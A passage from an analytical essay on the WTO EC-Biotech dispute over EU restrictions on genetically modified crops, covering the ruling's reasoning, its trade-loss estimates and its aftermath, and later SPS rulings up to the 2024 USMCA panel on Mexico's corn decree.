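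The panel asked seven international bodies, including the World Health Organization and the secretariat of the biodiversity convention, for reference works and official documents that might clarify terms in the SPS Agreement. But it did not rely on the provisions the EU had picked out from the two treaties. The panel said that the EU had not explained how these provisions were relevant, and that after considering them carefully, it did not find relying on them "necessary or appropriate".

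That was a thin explanation, and the complaint about relevance was doubtful, because the EU's briefs had connected the Protocol to particular issues. On undue delay, the EU noted that the Protocol generally gives a government 270 days to decide on an import but allows more time if it asks for more information. On the national bans, the EU cited a right to change a decision when new science appears. It also cited an annex on risk assessment, under which a lack of knowledge or consensus should not necessarily be taken to mean that a risk is absent or acceptable.

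The panel could probably have discussed these provisions and reached the same conclusions, and its ruling would have been easier to defend. The 270-day period hardly helps a government that left applications undecided for years, especially where its own scientists had finished their work. The annex might have helped Austria argue that a favourable assessment did not prove the evidence sufficient, but it warns only about how to interpret missing knowledge and does not say that missing knowledge justifies a ban. The Protocol's preamble also says that the Protocol does not change its parties' rights and obligations under existing agreements, though it adds that this does not make the Protocol subordinate to them.

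### Environmental harm as a matter of pests and food

The panel made little use of environmental treaties, but it interpreted the SPS Agreement to cover many environmental risks, including the effects of a new crop on wild plants or butterflies. It did so even though the list of risks in Annex A(1) seems to be about threats such as fruit flies and salmonella and to have little to do with ecosystems.

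The panel read the list broadly. It reasoned that a modified plant that grows where nobody wants it can be a weed, and that weeds count as pests. So a rule meant to stop modified oilseed rape from spreading, or from crossing with wild relatives and producing hardier weeds, protects against a pest. The panel also found that the last item on the list, "other damage" from pests, can include damage to the environment. It therefore judged Austria's worries about monarch caterpillars and resistant insects under a treaty that most people associate with food safety and quarantine.

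Peel (2006), in *A GMO by Any Other Name . . . Might Be an SPS Risk!*, considered these perhaps the most extraordinary findings in the ruling. She pointed out that the agreement now reached health and environmental risks only indirectly connected with pests. If later tribunals agreed, governments might have to provide scientific justification for many other environmental laws that affect trade.

The panel's broad reading has some merit. The harm from an invasive plant does not depend on whether it came from a laboratory or a foreign ecosystem, and it would be odd to require a risk assessment in only one case. But combined with the panel's approach to treaties, this reading left environmental regulators in a difficult position, because they had to satisfy the SPS Agreement's scientific tests with no assurance that the agreements governments had negotiated specifically for environmental risks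 would be used to interpret those tests.

### One ban, two purposes

A rule's purpose decides whether the SPS Agreement covers it, so the panel also had to consider rules with more than one purpose. The EU argued that if a government acts for two reasons and the Agreement lists only one of them, its act is in effect two measures, even in a single document. Argentina objected that one measure could not be a series of measures.

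The panel considered a hypothetical country with two laws that impose the same requirement on a product, one for a purpose on the SPS list and the other for a purpose outside it. Only the first law is an SPS measure. The country then merges the laws, writing the requirement once and stating both purposes. The panel saw no reason why merging them should change the legal position. The SPS Agreement applies to the requirement to the extent that it serves the SPS purpose, and a panel must judge it under another agreement, such as the TBT Agreement or the GATT, to the extent that it serves the other purpose.

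The United States and Argentina relied on Article 1.5 of the TBT Agreement, which excludes SPS measures from that treaty. The panel answered that the exclusion applies only to the part of a requirement that is an SPS measure. It also reasoned that if a rule with two purposes counted only as an SPS measure, a careful government would pass the same rule twice to keep both defences available, which would make its laws harder to follow.

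Suppose a country bans a modified salmon because it might cause allergic reactions, and also because many of its citizens believe that people should not redesign animals. The health reason falls under the SPS Agreement, so the ban must be based on a risk assessment or meet the conditions for a provisional measure. If it does neither, it fails as a health measure. The ethical reason may still save it, because a panel cannot require a risk assessment for a moral belief, but the government would have to show that the ban complies with the other WTO agreements. The GATT, for instance, has an exception for measures necessary to protect public morals. The GATS has a similar exception, and in a dispute about online gambling WTO tribunals accepted under it that moral standards differ between societies.

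The ethical reason must be able to support the ban by itself. The panel limited its reasoning to requirements that a government could split into two identical ones, each with its own justification. This works well for a complete ban, which either purpose might justify, but less well for more finely adjusted rules. If the country instead allowed the salmon but required a label for shoppers who object to it, and made sellers report allergic reactions, the label could still be justified without the health argument, but the reporting duty could not. A limit on sales might be so strict only because legislators had both concerns, and nobody would know what limit they would have chosen for one of them, or whether they would have passed the law at all.

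The odd result is that a government needs scientific support to ban a food it suspects is poisonous, but not to ban the same food because it finds it immoral, although most people would think poisoning the better reason. The rules differ because science can test a claim about poison but not a claim about morality. A moral claim can also be a cover for protectionism, so a panel has to look for other signs. If the country with the salmon ban let its own fish farms sell a modified trout, for example, few people would believe that it objected to redesigning animals.

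Some lawyers feared that governments would exploit this by presenting health measures as something else. In *Worth Shopping Around?*, Downes (2015) re-examined that fear after later rulings on the TBT Agreement and questioned the common assumption that a government always has more freedom under that treaty than under the SPS Agreement. The *EC–Biotech* panel treated all nine national bans as SPS measures, so it never had to decide whether a moral objection could have justified one.

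## 2006 to 2026: what the EU changed and what losing cost it

The ruling required the EU to end anything that remained of the moratorium, finish the 24 delayed approval procedures and bring the nine national bans into line with the SPS Agreement. The EU did not appeal. It had little reason to, because the panel had not required changes to its approval legislation and approvals had already resumed. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de-facto GM moratorium* reports that the EU had decided on ten applications since the complaint began and that the Commission considered the ruling obsolete.

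### The deadline and the retaliation request

On 19 December 2006, four weeks after the Dispute Settlement Body adopted the ruling, the EU promised to comply but said it needed time because the issues were complex and sensitive. It later agreed with the three complainants that it would have twelve months from adoption. When that period ran out on 21 November 2007, they extended it to 11 January 2008.

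After that date, Canada and Argentina kept granting extensions, some as short as a month or two, while they negotiated. The United States instead asked on 17 January 2008 for permission to retaliate. According to USTR, the EU objected on 6 February, which sent the request to arbitration, and the arbitrator suspended work on 18 February because both sides asked.

The two governments had planned the suspension. On 14 January, three days before the American request, they had signed a sequencing agreement. WTO rules do not say clearly whether a complainant can retaliate before a second ruling finds that the loser has failed to comply. Under the agreement, the arbitration can resume only after such a ruling. The United States thus kept its right to retaliate, but said it would not seek the second ruling while it tried to restore normal trade. The Congressional Research Service reports that Senator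 Grassley, who had wanted a harder line, accepted that retaliation might not succeed.

### Two settlements and one open complaint

Canada settled on 15 July 2009, and Argentina followed on 18 March 2010. The EU agreed to hold talks twice a year in return for an end to each complaint. The topics include pending approvals, bans by member states, and the trade problems that arise when the EU approves a crop later than the exporting country does. The European Commission (2009) said it did not expect to change its laws on modified crops as a result of the Canadian settlement.

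Canada mainly wanted to sell canola, a kind of oilseed rape. Its canola exports to Europe had peaked at $425 million in 1994, according to a government statement quoted in a 2009 blog post, *The WTO GMO Dispute Is 1/3 Over*. A Monsanto spokeswoman said that in March 2009 the EU had approved the last modified seed that Canadian farmers were using. Canada then had what it needed, and it settled four months later. The American biotechnology trade association, BIO (2009), was less satisfied. It said 70 products were waiting for approval, up from 40 a year earlier, and that the EU's system "continues to be broken".

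The complaint that the United States filed more than 23 years ago is still open. The EU reports on it at the regular meetings of the Dispute Settlement Body and holds talks with the United States twice a year, much as it does with Canada and Argentina under their settlements. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the United States complained that the Commission had authorised only two products so far that year. It asked for final approval of every product that the European Food Safety Authority had finished assessing.

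The EU usually answers that the ruling does not cover its approval system, as it did again in July 2026. That is correct about the legislation. It is also doubtful that a ruling on a halt in force in 2003 covers a slow decision on a crop whose developer applied twenty years later. The United States might need to file a new complaint to challenge such a delay.

### Estimates of the lost trade

American industry groups estimated that the moratorium cost about $300 million a year in lost maize exports, not counting other crops. That is close to the value of all the maize the United States sold to the EU each year before the halt, so the groups were attributing the loss of nearly the whole trade to the moratorium.

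Disdier and Fontagné (2009), in *Trade Impact of European Measures on GMOs Condemned by the WTO Panel*, made a broader estimate for CEPII, a French research centre on international economics. They used a gravity equation, a standard way to predict trade between two countries from their economic size, the distance between them and similar factors. If trade falls well below the prediction while a restriction is in force, economists can attribute the gap to the restriction.

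Disdier and Fontagné used data from 1994 to 2005, so they could compare trade before and after the EU's measures. They studied maize, oilseed rape, cotton seed and two categories of animal feed that include maize by-products. They left out soybeans because the only modified soybean that farmers grew commercially had received EU approval before the moratorium. Their equation accounted for conditions in each exporting and importing country in each year, so a recession in Spain, for example, would not look like an effect of the moratorium. They estimated the combined effect of the moratorium and the delays to individual products, because the two overlapped too much to separate, and treated the national bans separately.

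The table gives their results for the moratorium and the product delays. The losses are in millions of dollars a year for 2003 to 2005, and a dash means they found no significant loss or had nothing to estimate.

| Product | Average fall in the complainants' exports to the EU | US loss | Canadian loss | Argentine loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize seed | 89.4% | 472 | 68 | – |
| Other maize | 71.1% | 380 | 103 | – |
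| Oilseed rape | 99.4% | 267 | 35 | – |
| Cotton seed | 98.3% | 382 | – | 36 |
| Starch residues | 70.5% | 412 | 64 | – |
| Animal feed preparations | 47.3% | – | 75 | – |

With the national bans included, the United States lost $1.97 billion a year, Canada $349.6 million and Argentina $52.2 million. The losses were more than a quarter of what the United States and Canada earned from exporting these products, but less than 4% for Argentina, which had allowed its farmers to grow only modified crops that its main customers had approved.

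The national bans accounted for only about 3% of the three countries' combined losses. The German and Greek bans cut exports of the affected crops to those countries by 95% or more, but each applied to only one national market. Austria's bans, which took up much of the panel's attention, had no statistically significant effect on trade.

The American total is more than six times the industry's figure, partly because it covers more products. It is also much less certain than its precision suggests. Disdier and Fontagné calculated losses by scaling up a country's actual sales by the estimated effect of the measures, so a small error in the estimate becomes a large error in dollars. Their result for maize seed implies that the United States was selling about $62 million a year to the EU and would have sold about $534 million without the measures. If the estimated effect is off by one standard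 error, a normal margin of uncertainty, the loss could be as low as $234 million or as high as $901 million. For oilseed rape, they calculated a loss of $267 million from actual American sales of only about $135,000 a year.

Another difficulty with the estimate is that Europeans who did not want modified food might have bought less of it even without a moratorium. Disdier and Fontagné reasoned that such a reaction would have begun in 1996, when the first shipments arrived, and would already show in the data before the EU's measures took effect. This requires that consumers did not turn further against modified food later, which is hard to assume given the food scares of 1999. The estimate also leaves out sales that exporters made elsewhere. Disdier and Fontagné cite earlier research which found that sellers of Canadian oilseed rape and American maize soon had other buyers.

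### Why the size of the loss matters

Retaliation has to be equivalent to the trade harm, so the estimate of that harm limits how much the winner may retaliate. If the United States had resumed the arbitration, the arbitrator would have had to choose a figure. American tariffs would have been an irritation to the EU at $300 million a year, but at nearly $2 billion they could have hurt many European exporters outside agriculture.

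An arbitrator would probably not have accepted the full $1.97 billion. WTO retaliation is meant to end a breach, not to compensate for past losses, so only harm that continued after the January 2008 deadline would have counted. By then the EU had approved more products than in 2003 to 2005. Harm to countries that had not joined the complaint would not have counted either. Brazil was one of them, and Disdier and Fontagné estimated that the EU's measures cut its cotton seed exports to the EU by 99.5%.

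No arbitrator ever set an amount for retaliation. The EU faced no authorised retaliation over the moratorium or the bans, and it did not have to pay for the trade lost since 1999. Losing committed it to regular talks and reports, and the possibility of American tariffs may have put some pressure on it.

In the same study, Disdier and Fontagné suggest that one reason the EU faced a case was the size of its market, since a long and complicated case is worth bringing only if there is a lot of trade to win back. No one challenged New Zealand or Norway, although their restrictions also reduced the three complainants' exports. New Zealand's moratorium, which lasted until October 2003, cut their exports of oilseed rape there by an estimated 99.3%, and Norway's refusal to approve modified maize cut their maize exports there by 83.8%.

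### Approvals resumed, but governments still disagreed

The EU authorised 21 modified products between August 2003, when the panel began, and July 2009. By December 2010 the number was 34, according to the WTO (2010), though the United States complained that there had been none since August. Nearly all of these decisions allowed companies to import a crop or sell it as food or feed, rather than allowing farmers to grow it in Europe. The Amflora potato, which the EU approved in 2010 for making industrial starch, was the first modified crop to get permission for growing since MON 810 maize in 1998.

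Member states still cannot agree on most applications. Under the current procedure, the Commission puts a draft decision to a standing committee of national representatives. If there is no qualified majority for or against the draft, the committee has given "no opinion" and the draft goes to an Appeal Committee. If that committee gives no opinion either, the Commission can adopt the decision alone. *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026), describes two recent rounds. The Appeal Committee gave no opinion on four drafts on 2 June, and the Commission adopted them on 29 June. Three more drafts went through both committees in June and July without an opinion.

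The European Parliament regularly objects as well. On 21 October 2026 it voted 442 to 196 against renewing the authorisation of a modified soybean. Votemap's *Objection to the renewal of the authorisation for GM soya MON 87769* counts this as the 31st objection of the current term. The objections are not binding, and the Commission has continued to authorise the products.

Governments therefore disagree much as they did in 1999, but the effect is different. During the moratorium, the Commission did not advance applications that governments had blocked or that it expected them to block. In June 2026, a deadlocked vote in the Appeal Committee delayed the final decision by less than four weeks.

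### Crops for European fields

Applications to grow modified crops have fared much worse. The American seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to sell 1507, an insect-resistant maize, for planting, and the European Food Safety Authority assessed it favourably in 2005. In February 2009 the regulatory committee could not agree on the draft approval. The Commission should then have sent a proposal to the Council but did not, as with Monsanto's two types of cotton ten years earlier.

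Pioneer sued, and in September 2013 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed to act. Pioneer could bring this case itself, whereas at the WTO it would have needed a government to do so. But the court could only make the Commission take the next step, which was to send its proposal to the Council. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments there opposed the maize. They did not have enough votes to reject it, so the decision returned to the Commission, which still did not approve the maize.

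The EU then changed the law to make such approvals less contentious. Directive 2015/412, adopted in March 2015, lets a member state keep a modified crop out of its fields even if the EU has approved it. The state can ask the company to exclude its territory from the approval. If the company refuses, the state can ban the crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, as long as these do not conflict with the EU's environmental risk assessment. By October 2015, 19 governments had asked to exclude all or part of their territory.

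Austria lost at the WTO because it could not support its claims about the dangers of modified maize with a risk assessment. Under the 2015 law, it no longer has to make such claims to stop farmers from planting the maize. A ban under that law would still have to comply with the GATT or the TBT Agreement, and no WTO panel has ruled on one. The law covers only growing, so it does not affect grain imports, but it can reduce seed sales. Maize seed was the largest single American loss in Disdier and Fontagné's estimate.

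The latest change concerns new genomic techniques, mainly gene editing, which can alter a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from another species. The European Parliament gave final approval to a law on plants made with these techniques in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026). ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) says the negotiations lasted more than eight years. The Commission's original 2023 proposal was to exempt edited plants from most GMO rules if ordinary breeding could have produced the same changes.

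Slovakia has sued the Parliament and the Council over the new law, and a German association of organic plant breeders has brought its own case, as GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported in September. GMWatch, which campaigns against modified crops, also notes that the industry has failed to roll back the restrictions on older kinds of modified crops. Crops like those in the WTO dispute still need full approval.

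### Enforcement without an Appellate Body

If the dispute began today, the EU could avoid a binding ruling by filing an appeal that nobody can hear. It has already used this option in another dispute. In October 2025 a panel ruled against EU duties on stainless steel from Indonesia, and Third World Network reports that both sides appealed the following month.

The loss of the Appellate Body also weakens the American position in the biotech case. The United States can resume its retaliation request only after a ruling that the EU has not complied. If it asked for that ruling and won, the EU could appeal, and the arbitration would probably stay suspended. Yet the United States still opposes new appointments. A proposal by 132 members to start filling the vacancies failed for the 102nd time when the United States rejected it on 24 November 2026, according to WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel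 regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States objects that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to, and says it has identified 56 examples.

Some WTO members have set up a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which arbitrators hear appeals against panel reports in disputes between participants. The EU and Canada take part, but the United States does not. In a new dispute like *EC–Biotech*, Canada could therefore obtain a final decision against the EU, while the United States could do so only if the EU chose not to appeal to the empty Appellate Body.

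A panel report can help a complainant even if it doesn't become binding. China gained time to negotiate with Türkiye over restrictions on electric vehicles when the two governments repeatedly asked together to postpone adoption of a panel report circulated in July 2026. Neither government has to appeal during the talks, and the panel's findings are already public.

Powerful governments can also act without a WTO ruling. The United States has imposed duties of 25% and 12.5% on Brazilian products after investigations under its own trade law, and Brazil asked for a WTO panel on them in November 2026. A government whose restrictions hurt American companies may now have more to fear from such tariffs than from losing a WTO case.

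### How much the ruling changed

The ruling arguably changed little. The EU approved its first new product in May 2004, more than two years before the panel reported. It kept its legislation, and the Commission went on to delay maize 1507 at a step where it had also stalled applications during the moratorium. The United States still complains of undue delay. The national bans also persisted. In June 2005, while the panel was still working, the Council voted against a Commission proposal to make governments lift their bans, and the 2015 law now lets many of those governments keep the crops out of their fields.

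One reason to think the effect was larger is that the EU has not returned to a general, unwritten halt. The Commission now regularly approves imports over the objections of many governments and the Parliament, which it did not do during the moratorium. The EU also has to report its progress to other WTO members, naming the products and vote dates. Howse (2026), in *THE WORLD TRADE ORGANIZATION AFTER TRUMP*, argues that international rules can change how governments discuss and pursue policies even where compliance is poor. The EU's reports are a modest example, because officials who have to list their decisions at every regular meeting would find it hard to deny a new halt.

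It is difficult to say how much of this change the WTO caused. Approvals resumed a year after the case began, but also eight months after the EU adopted the labelling and traceability laws that the five governments had demanded, so they might have resumed without any dispute. However, some of those governments still wanted to wait, and the Commission went ahead without a majority while the panel was examining its conduct. The pending case probably made that decision easier to defend, or at least made waiting longer riskier.

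The EU gave way mainly on imports, which mattered most to the exporting countries, and much less on growing genetically modified crops in Europe. Trade pressure would explain that pattern, but so would pressure from European livestock farmers and feed companies, who depend on imported maize and soybeans. By 2010 European feed manufacturers were complaining about short supplies and asking for looser rules. The WTO complaint most likely helped to end the general moratorium, and the ruling made it harder to bring back, but neither gave exporters quick approvals or opened most European fields to modified crops.

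## 2008 to 2026: how later rulings altered the tests

Nobody appealed *EC–Biotech*, so the Appellate Body never reviewed it. But in October 2008 the Appellate Body examined some of the same reasoning in a dispute about beef, and made it easier for a government to restrict a product when new evidence appears. Later rulings on delay have been less helpful to governments that want to wait.

### New evidence about old hormones

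In 1998 the EU lost a WTO case over its ban on meat from cattle treated with six growth hormones. When it kept the ban, the United States and Canada retaliated. In 2003 the EU adopted a new directive that kept a permanent ban for one hormone, oestradiol-17β, for which the EU said it now had a risk assessment, and made the ban on the other five provisional under Article 5.7. The EU then brought its own case, *Continued Suspension*, to make the two countries stop retaliating.

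The EU had the same problem as Austria had with maize, because scientists had already assessed the risk. JECFA, an expert committee of the UN's food agency and the World Health Organization, had evaluated all six hormones. The panel in the beef dispute accepted that evidence could become insufficient again, but only if a "critical mass" of new evidence called into question the basic principles of existing knowledge.

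The WTO's Appellate Body reversed this finding in *United States* (2008). It placed scientific change on a spectrum from small advances that leave earlier conclusions intact to rare paradigm shifts, and said that making governments wait for a paradigm shift would be "too inflexible an approach". Under paragraph 703, a government may take a provisional measure when new evidence from a qualified and respected source casts doubt on whether the existing evidence still allows a sufficiently objective assessment. The new evidence need not be complete enough to support a new assessment.

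A 1994 study by Klein and colleagues used a test 100 times more sensitive than older ones and found much less natural oestradiol in young children than scientists had expected. If children produce so little themselves, a small amount from beef might matter more. One expert called the new method a "quantum leap". Another said that nobody had adequately validated it, but accepted that levels in boys were probably lower than previously thought. The panel set the study aside because it did not overturn the fundamentals of the existing science. The Appellate Body held that this threshold was too high, and that the panel should have looked further into whether the finding also mattered for the other five hormones.

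The Appellate Body also held that the chance of learning more from further research does not make the evidence insufficient. A government must have some evidence that a risk exists, and it should be able to say what evidence is missing and how it intends to get it. Insufficiency is "not a perennial state, but rather a transitory one". A panel should take any emergency into account when it judges the government's efforts.

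*Continued Suspension* displaces the step in the 2006 reasoning that did most to defeat the national bans. The *EC–Biotech* panel had inferred from the EU committees' favourable assessments that the scientific evidence was sufficient. An earlier assessment is now evidence of sufficiency that a government can rebut. A government can also act on alarming evidence about an approved crop before a new assessment is ready, which avoids the result that Pauwelyn had called absurd.

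Austria might still have lost. In the hormones dispute, the EU was challenging assessments by JECFA, an international body, and the Appellate Body emphasised that the EU had chosen a stricter level of protection than the international standard. Austria was disputing assessments by the EU's own committees, which had looked at its objections and rejected them.

### What a strict level of protection changes

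The *EC–Biotech* panel had said that a country's tolerance for risk does not affect whether the evidence is sufficient. The panel in the beef dispute quoted that reasoning with approval and concluded that the two questions "must be disconnected". The Appellate Body reversed this too. It reasoned that a government that wants more protection than an international standard provides may need research that nobody did for the standard, so its chosen level of protection can affect the scope and methods of its assessment. Even the United States and Canada accepted this at the hearing.

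This favours a cautious government up to a point. A government that accepts almost no risk can now argue that the existing studies are too imprecise for its purposes. But the Appellate Body said that the chosen level of protection does not determine in advance whether the evidence is sufficient, and that deciding this must remain "a rigorous and objective process".

*Continued Suspension* also changed how panels review a finished risk assessment under Article 5.1. A panel should check that the government relied on qualified and respected sources, that its reasoning is coherent and objective, and that the conclusions reasonably support the measure. It should not decide for itself which scientists are right, so an assessment that follows a minority view can pass. A respected scientist's criticism of an existing assessment may support a provisional measure under Article 5.7, even without a new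 assessment, if it casts enough doubt on the old conclusions. This gives short, critical papers a legal use that they lacked under the 2006 ruling.

A risk assessment may also cover the misuse of a product. The EU had studied the effects of putting hormone implants in the wrong part of the animal or using the wrong dose, and found that residues could be up to several hundred times higher than in untreated meat. The panel had not considered this evidence, although its experts had assumed in their advice that farmers would follow good veterinary practice. The Appellate Body held that the panel had to consider it.

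The Appellate Body also objected to two of the experts the panel had consulted, because they had taken part in the JECFA work the EU was criticising and this compromised the panel's impartiality. A government that challenges an official assessment can therefore expect the panel to consult experts who did not help write it.

The Appellate Body did not decide whether the EU's bans were lawful. It found too many errors in the panel's analysis, and the facts were too contested for it to settle the question on appeal.

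### A legislature that withheld the money

The next important ruling concerned a halt that a legislature had written into law. A country that wants to sell poultry to the United States must first show that its inspection system is equivalent to the American one. In the Omnibus Appropriations Act of 2009, Congress barred the Department of Agriculture from spending money on rules to allow poultry imports from China. Officials therefore could not work on China's request, although Congress had neither rejected it nor changed the food-safety standards. When the Dispute Settlement Body adopted the ruling, the WTO (2010) reported China's claim that the United States had kept Chinese poultry out through annual spending laws since 2007.

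The funding ban, Section 727 of the act, resembled the EU's moratorium because it stopped an approval procedure without deciding whether the product was safe. According to InforMEA, the United States argued that it needed time to verify China's safety procedures after China changed them. But Section 727 prevented the officials responsible from verifying them.

In 2010 the panel in *US – Poultry (China)* found that Section 727 caused undue delay, even though the provision lasted only from March to September 2009, much less time than the delays in *EC–Biotech*. This fits the *EC–Biotech* panel's 2006 view that the reason for a delay matters more than its length.

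The panel also found that the funding ban was itself an SPS measure, because Congress had adopted it out of concern about contaminated food from China. The ban therefore needed a risk assessment, and the United States had none. This is the main difference from *EC–Biotech*, where Cho had wanted the panel to take the same approach to the EU's moratorium.

The Appellate Body's ruling in *Australia – Apples*, later the same year, supports the same conclusion. It requires a "clear and objective relationship" between an SPS measure and one of the purposes listed in the SPS Agreement, which a panel can find in the measure's text, the surrounding rules or the way the measure operates. The five governments that announced the EU's moratorium had cited precaution and the need for better risk assessment, so a panel applying this definition might well treat the moratorium as an SPS measure. The *EC–Biotech*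 ruling on this point therefore gives little protection to a government that openly halts approvals for health reasons.

Congress had already eased the outright funding ban, which many food-safety advocates had supported, before the poultry ruling. Its spending law for 2010 let the Department of Agriculture work on Chinese imports if certain preconditions were met, according to the Congressional Research Service (2010).

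### When a review takes too long

In *Australia – Apples*, the Appellate Body also had its first opportunity to interpret "undue delay". Australia had kept out New Zealand's apples for decades because of fire blight, a bacterial disease that kills fruit trees. New Zealand asked for access in 1999, and Australia did not finish its risk analysis until November 2006. It then allowed imports under strict conditions, which New Zealand challenged.

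The Appellate Body held that a government must carry out its procedures with "appropriate dispatch", without periods of time that are unwarranted, excessive, disproportionate or unjustifiable. A footnote in the WTO's report describes the 2006 panel's test, "no unjustifiable loss of time", as similar. The new wording gives the length of a delay a little more weight, since a delay can be disproportionate even if there is some reason for it. But a panel still has to examine the reasons case by case.

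New Zealand lost this claim because it had challenged the conditions Australia imposed at the end of the analysis, which had not caused the delay, instead of the analysis itself. A later panel read the Appellate Body's remarks as a hint that Australia might have been found in breach of the rule if New Zealand had challenged the slow analysis directly. Argentina had lost its claim about the EU's general moratorium through a comparable mistake.

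The same appeal made risk assessment somewhat more demanding for governments that rely on expert judgement. Australia had estimated the chance of an outbreak by having experts judge the probability of each step between a New Zealand orchard and an infected Australian tree. The Appellate Body accepted that experts may have to fill gaps in the data, but it upheld the finding that Australia should have explained how its experts reached their estimates.

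The longest wait was in *US – Animals*, which a panel decided in 2015. Carlson (2016) recounts that the United States prohibited imports of fresh Argentine beef after an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2001. In November 2002 Argentina asked the United States to readmit beef from the north of the country, and that request was still undecided when the case reached a panel. Argentina also wanted the United States to recognise Patagonia, in the south, as free of the disease.

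Argentina complained of an 11-year wait. According to the WTO's report on the case, Argentina argued that the American animal health agency, APHIS, had taken only two years to approve beef from Uruguay after an outbreak there. APHIS visited northern Argentina after another outbreak in 2006, but asked for no further information for more than six years. In September 2010 it wrote that it was "currently drafting a proposed rule" to admit the beef. Argentina also pointed to a 2009 spending provision, similar to the one on Chinese poultry, that had stopped work on its requests for about six months.

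The United States blamed much of the delay on Argentina. Argentina had taken more than a year to answer questions from 2003 and had postponed a 2013 site visit by several months. New outbreaks in 2003 and 2006 had required fresh analysis, and a 2005 strike at the Argentine animal health agency had raised doubts about the agency's ability to control the disease. The United States also said that Argentina had a history of concealing outbreaks, so officials had to check its information especially carefully.

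These were better reasons than the EU had offered for its moratorium, because they concerned the risk under review. The 2006 outbreak explains why APHIS had to look again at northern Argentina, but not why it then went more than six years without asking for more information. The panel found undue delay in the reviews of both regions.

The panel also applied the rule to a decision about a place instead of a product. It held that a review of whether a region is free of disease counts as an approval procedure if its purpose is to ensure that imports meet an SPS requirement. Governments therefore cannot avoid the duty to decide on time by calling a review something else.

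### Food from Japan after Fukushima

*Korea – Radionuclides* seemed likely to clarify how long a government can keep a provisional measure in place. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, South Korea banned some Japanese foods and required extra tests on others for radioactive substances. In 2013 it extended the bans to all fishery products from eight prefectures. Korea had imported 40,000 tonnes of Japanese seafood in 2012, including 5,000 tonnes of fishery products from those prefectures, according to SeafoodSource's *WTO Appellate Body upholds Korean restrictions on Japanese food imports*.

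In 2018 a panel ruled mostly for Japan. It accepted that Korea was justified in adopting its first restrictions, but found that Korea had kept them too long and that the wider 2013 ban went too far. It also found that the measures did not meet the conditions of Article 5.7. Third World Network criticised the panel for relying on experts' views about contamination in the food and paying less attention to the continuing leakage from the plant.

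The Appellate Body reversed most of this in April 2019. Japan had made no claim under Article 5.7, and Korea had not relied on it as a separate defence, so the panel had exceeded its mandate by ruling on it. The Appellate Body declared the findings on provisional measures moot and of no legal effect. The only important finding against Korea to survive was that it had not properly published the details of its restrictions.

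The ruling therefore did not change the duty to review a provisional measure within a reasonable period. Its treatment of milder alternatives under Article 5.6 helped governments more. Korea had described its level of protection in three ways: food no more radioactive than in an ordinary environment, exposure as low as reasonably achievable, and an upper limit on radiation dose of one millisievert a year. Japan proposed testing food for caesium, and the panel accepted that this would keep consumers below the upper limit.

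The Appellate Body held that the panel had concentrated on the numerical limit and neglected the other two aims. A milder measure has to achieve the government's whole level of protection, including any part expressed in words. This makes it harder for a complainant to show that an alternative is good enough. It also gives governments a reason to use vague language, although earlier rulings require them to state their level of protection precisely enough for a panel to apply it.

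Japan had also complained of discrimination, because Korea treated other countries' food less strictly. The panel had relied mainly on measured contamination to find that Japanese food and food from elsewhere now posed similar risks. The Appellate Body said the panel should also have considered conditions in Japan that could contaminate food in future. A government can thus treat a source of possible accidents differently even when the products tested so far show similar results.

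Japan did not claim a breach of Article 2.2 or 5.1, so Korea won without having to defend the scientific basis of its measures. The ruling is little guide to whether the restrictions would have passed the tests in those articles.

### Mexico's corn decree

The most recent major ruling on genetically modified crops came from a panel under the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. The USMCA uses the SPS Agreement's definition of a risk assessment. Its panels' decisions do not bind WTO panels, but they show how other trade lawyers apply very similar rules.

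In February 2023 Mexico's president issued a decree that banned genetically modified corn in dough and tortillas. It also instructed officials to gradually replace the corn in animal feed and in industrial products for human food, but set no deadline. Mexico said it was protecting health, native varieties of corn and the communities that grow them. Mexicans eat corn every day, often in large amounts, so the government argued that they face more exposure than people elsewhere.

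On 20 December 2024, the USMCA panel in *Mexico — measures concerning genetically engineered corn* (2024) ruled for the United States on all seven of its claims. It found, among other things, that both parts of the decree were SPS measures and that Mexico had not based them on international standards or an appropriate risk assessment.

Mexico had offered a database of scientific publications as its risk assessment. The panel found that nobody had analysed the publications and that Mexico had not named the experts who compiled them. Mexico had not identified particular hazards, described their severity or estimated how much of them people would consume. It also had not addressed the assessments its own authorities made when they approved modified corn in earlier years.

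Austria had lost in 2006 for similar reasons. Mexico's claim about heavy consumption could have led to a stronger case, because other countries' assessments may assume that people eat less corn. Under *Continued Suspension*, a stricter level of protection can justify different research. The panel accepted that Mexico could choose zero risk as its level of protection, but Mexico still had to do the research.

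The panel was stricter than the WTO tribunals in one respect. Mexico argued that its plan for animal feed and industrial products was not yet an SPS measure because officials had not put it into effect. The panel disagreed, reasoning that the plan sent "a powerful signal to the market" even without a timetable. A WTO panel might not go as far, since the SPS Agreement covers measures that a government has "applied". But the ruling suggests that a government could face a complaint as soon as it formally commits to a restriction.

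Mexico also pointed out that its imports of modified corn had risen since the decree. Export Compliance Daily's *USMCA Dispute Panel Rules Against Mexico's GMO Corn Decree* (2024) reports that the panel said the United States did not have to show an actual effect on trade for its claim about import restrictions. The panel accepted that Mexico was acting on "genuine concerns in good faith" and suggested that Mexico examine these concerns in a proper risk assessment.

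Critics thought the panel gave too little weight to Mexico's other reasons. *Trade Panel Rules Against Food Sovereignty, Indigenous Rights and Biodiversity* (Treat, 2025) makes this criticism for the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, which had told the panel that Mexico was entitled to act on its commitments to Indigenous rights and biodiversity. The panel did not accept that the exceptions Mexico invoked covered the decree. A government with several purposes should therefore not assume that the non-scientific ones will justify a measure that fails on the science.

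Mexico complied quickly, declaring the disputed parts of the decree without effect in February 2025. USTR welcomed the step in *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*. Mexico had been the largest export market for American corn in 2024, buying $5.6 billion worth. In March 2025 it amended its constitution to prohibit farmers from planting genetically modified corn, so, like the EU, it gave way on imports but kept the crops out of its own fields.

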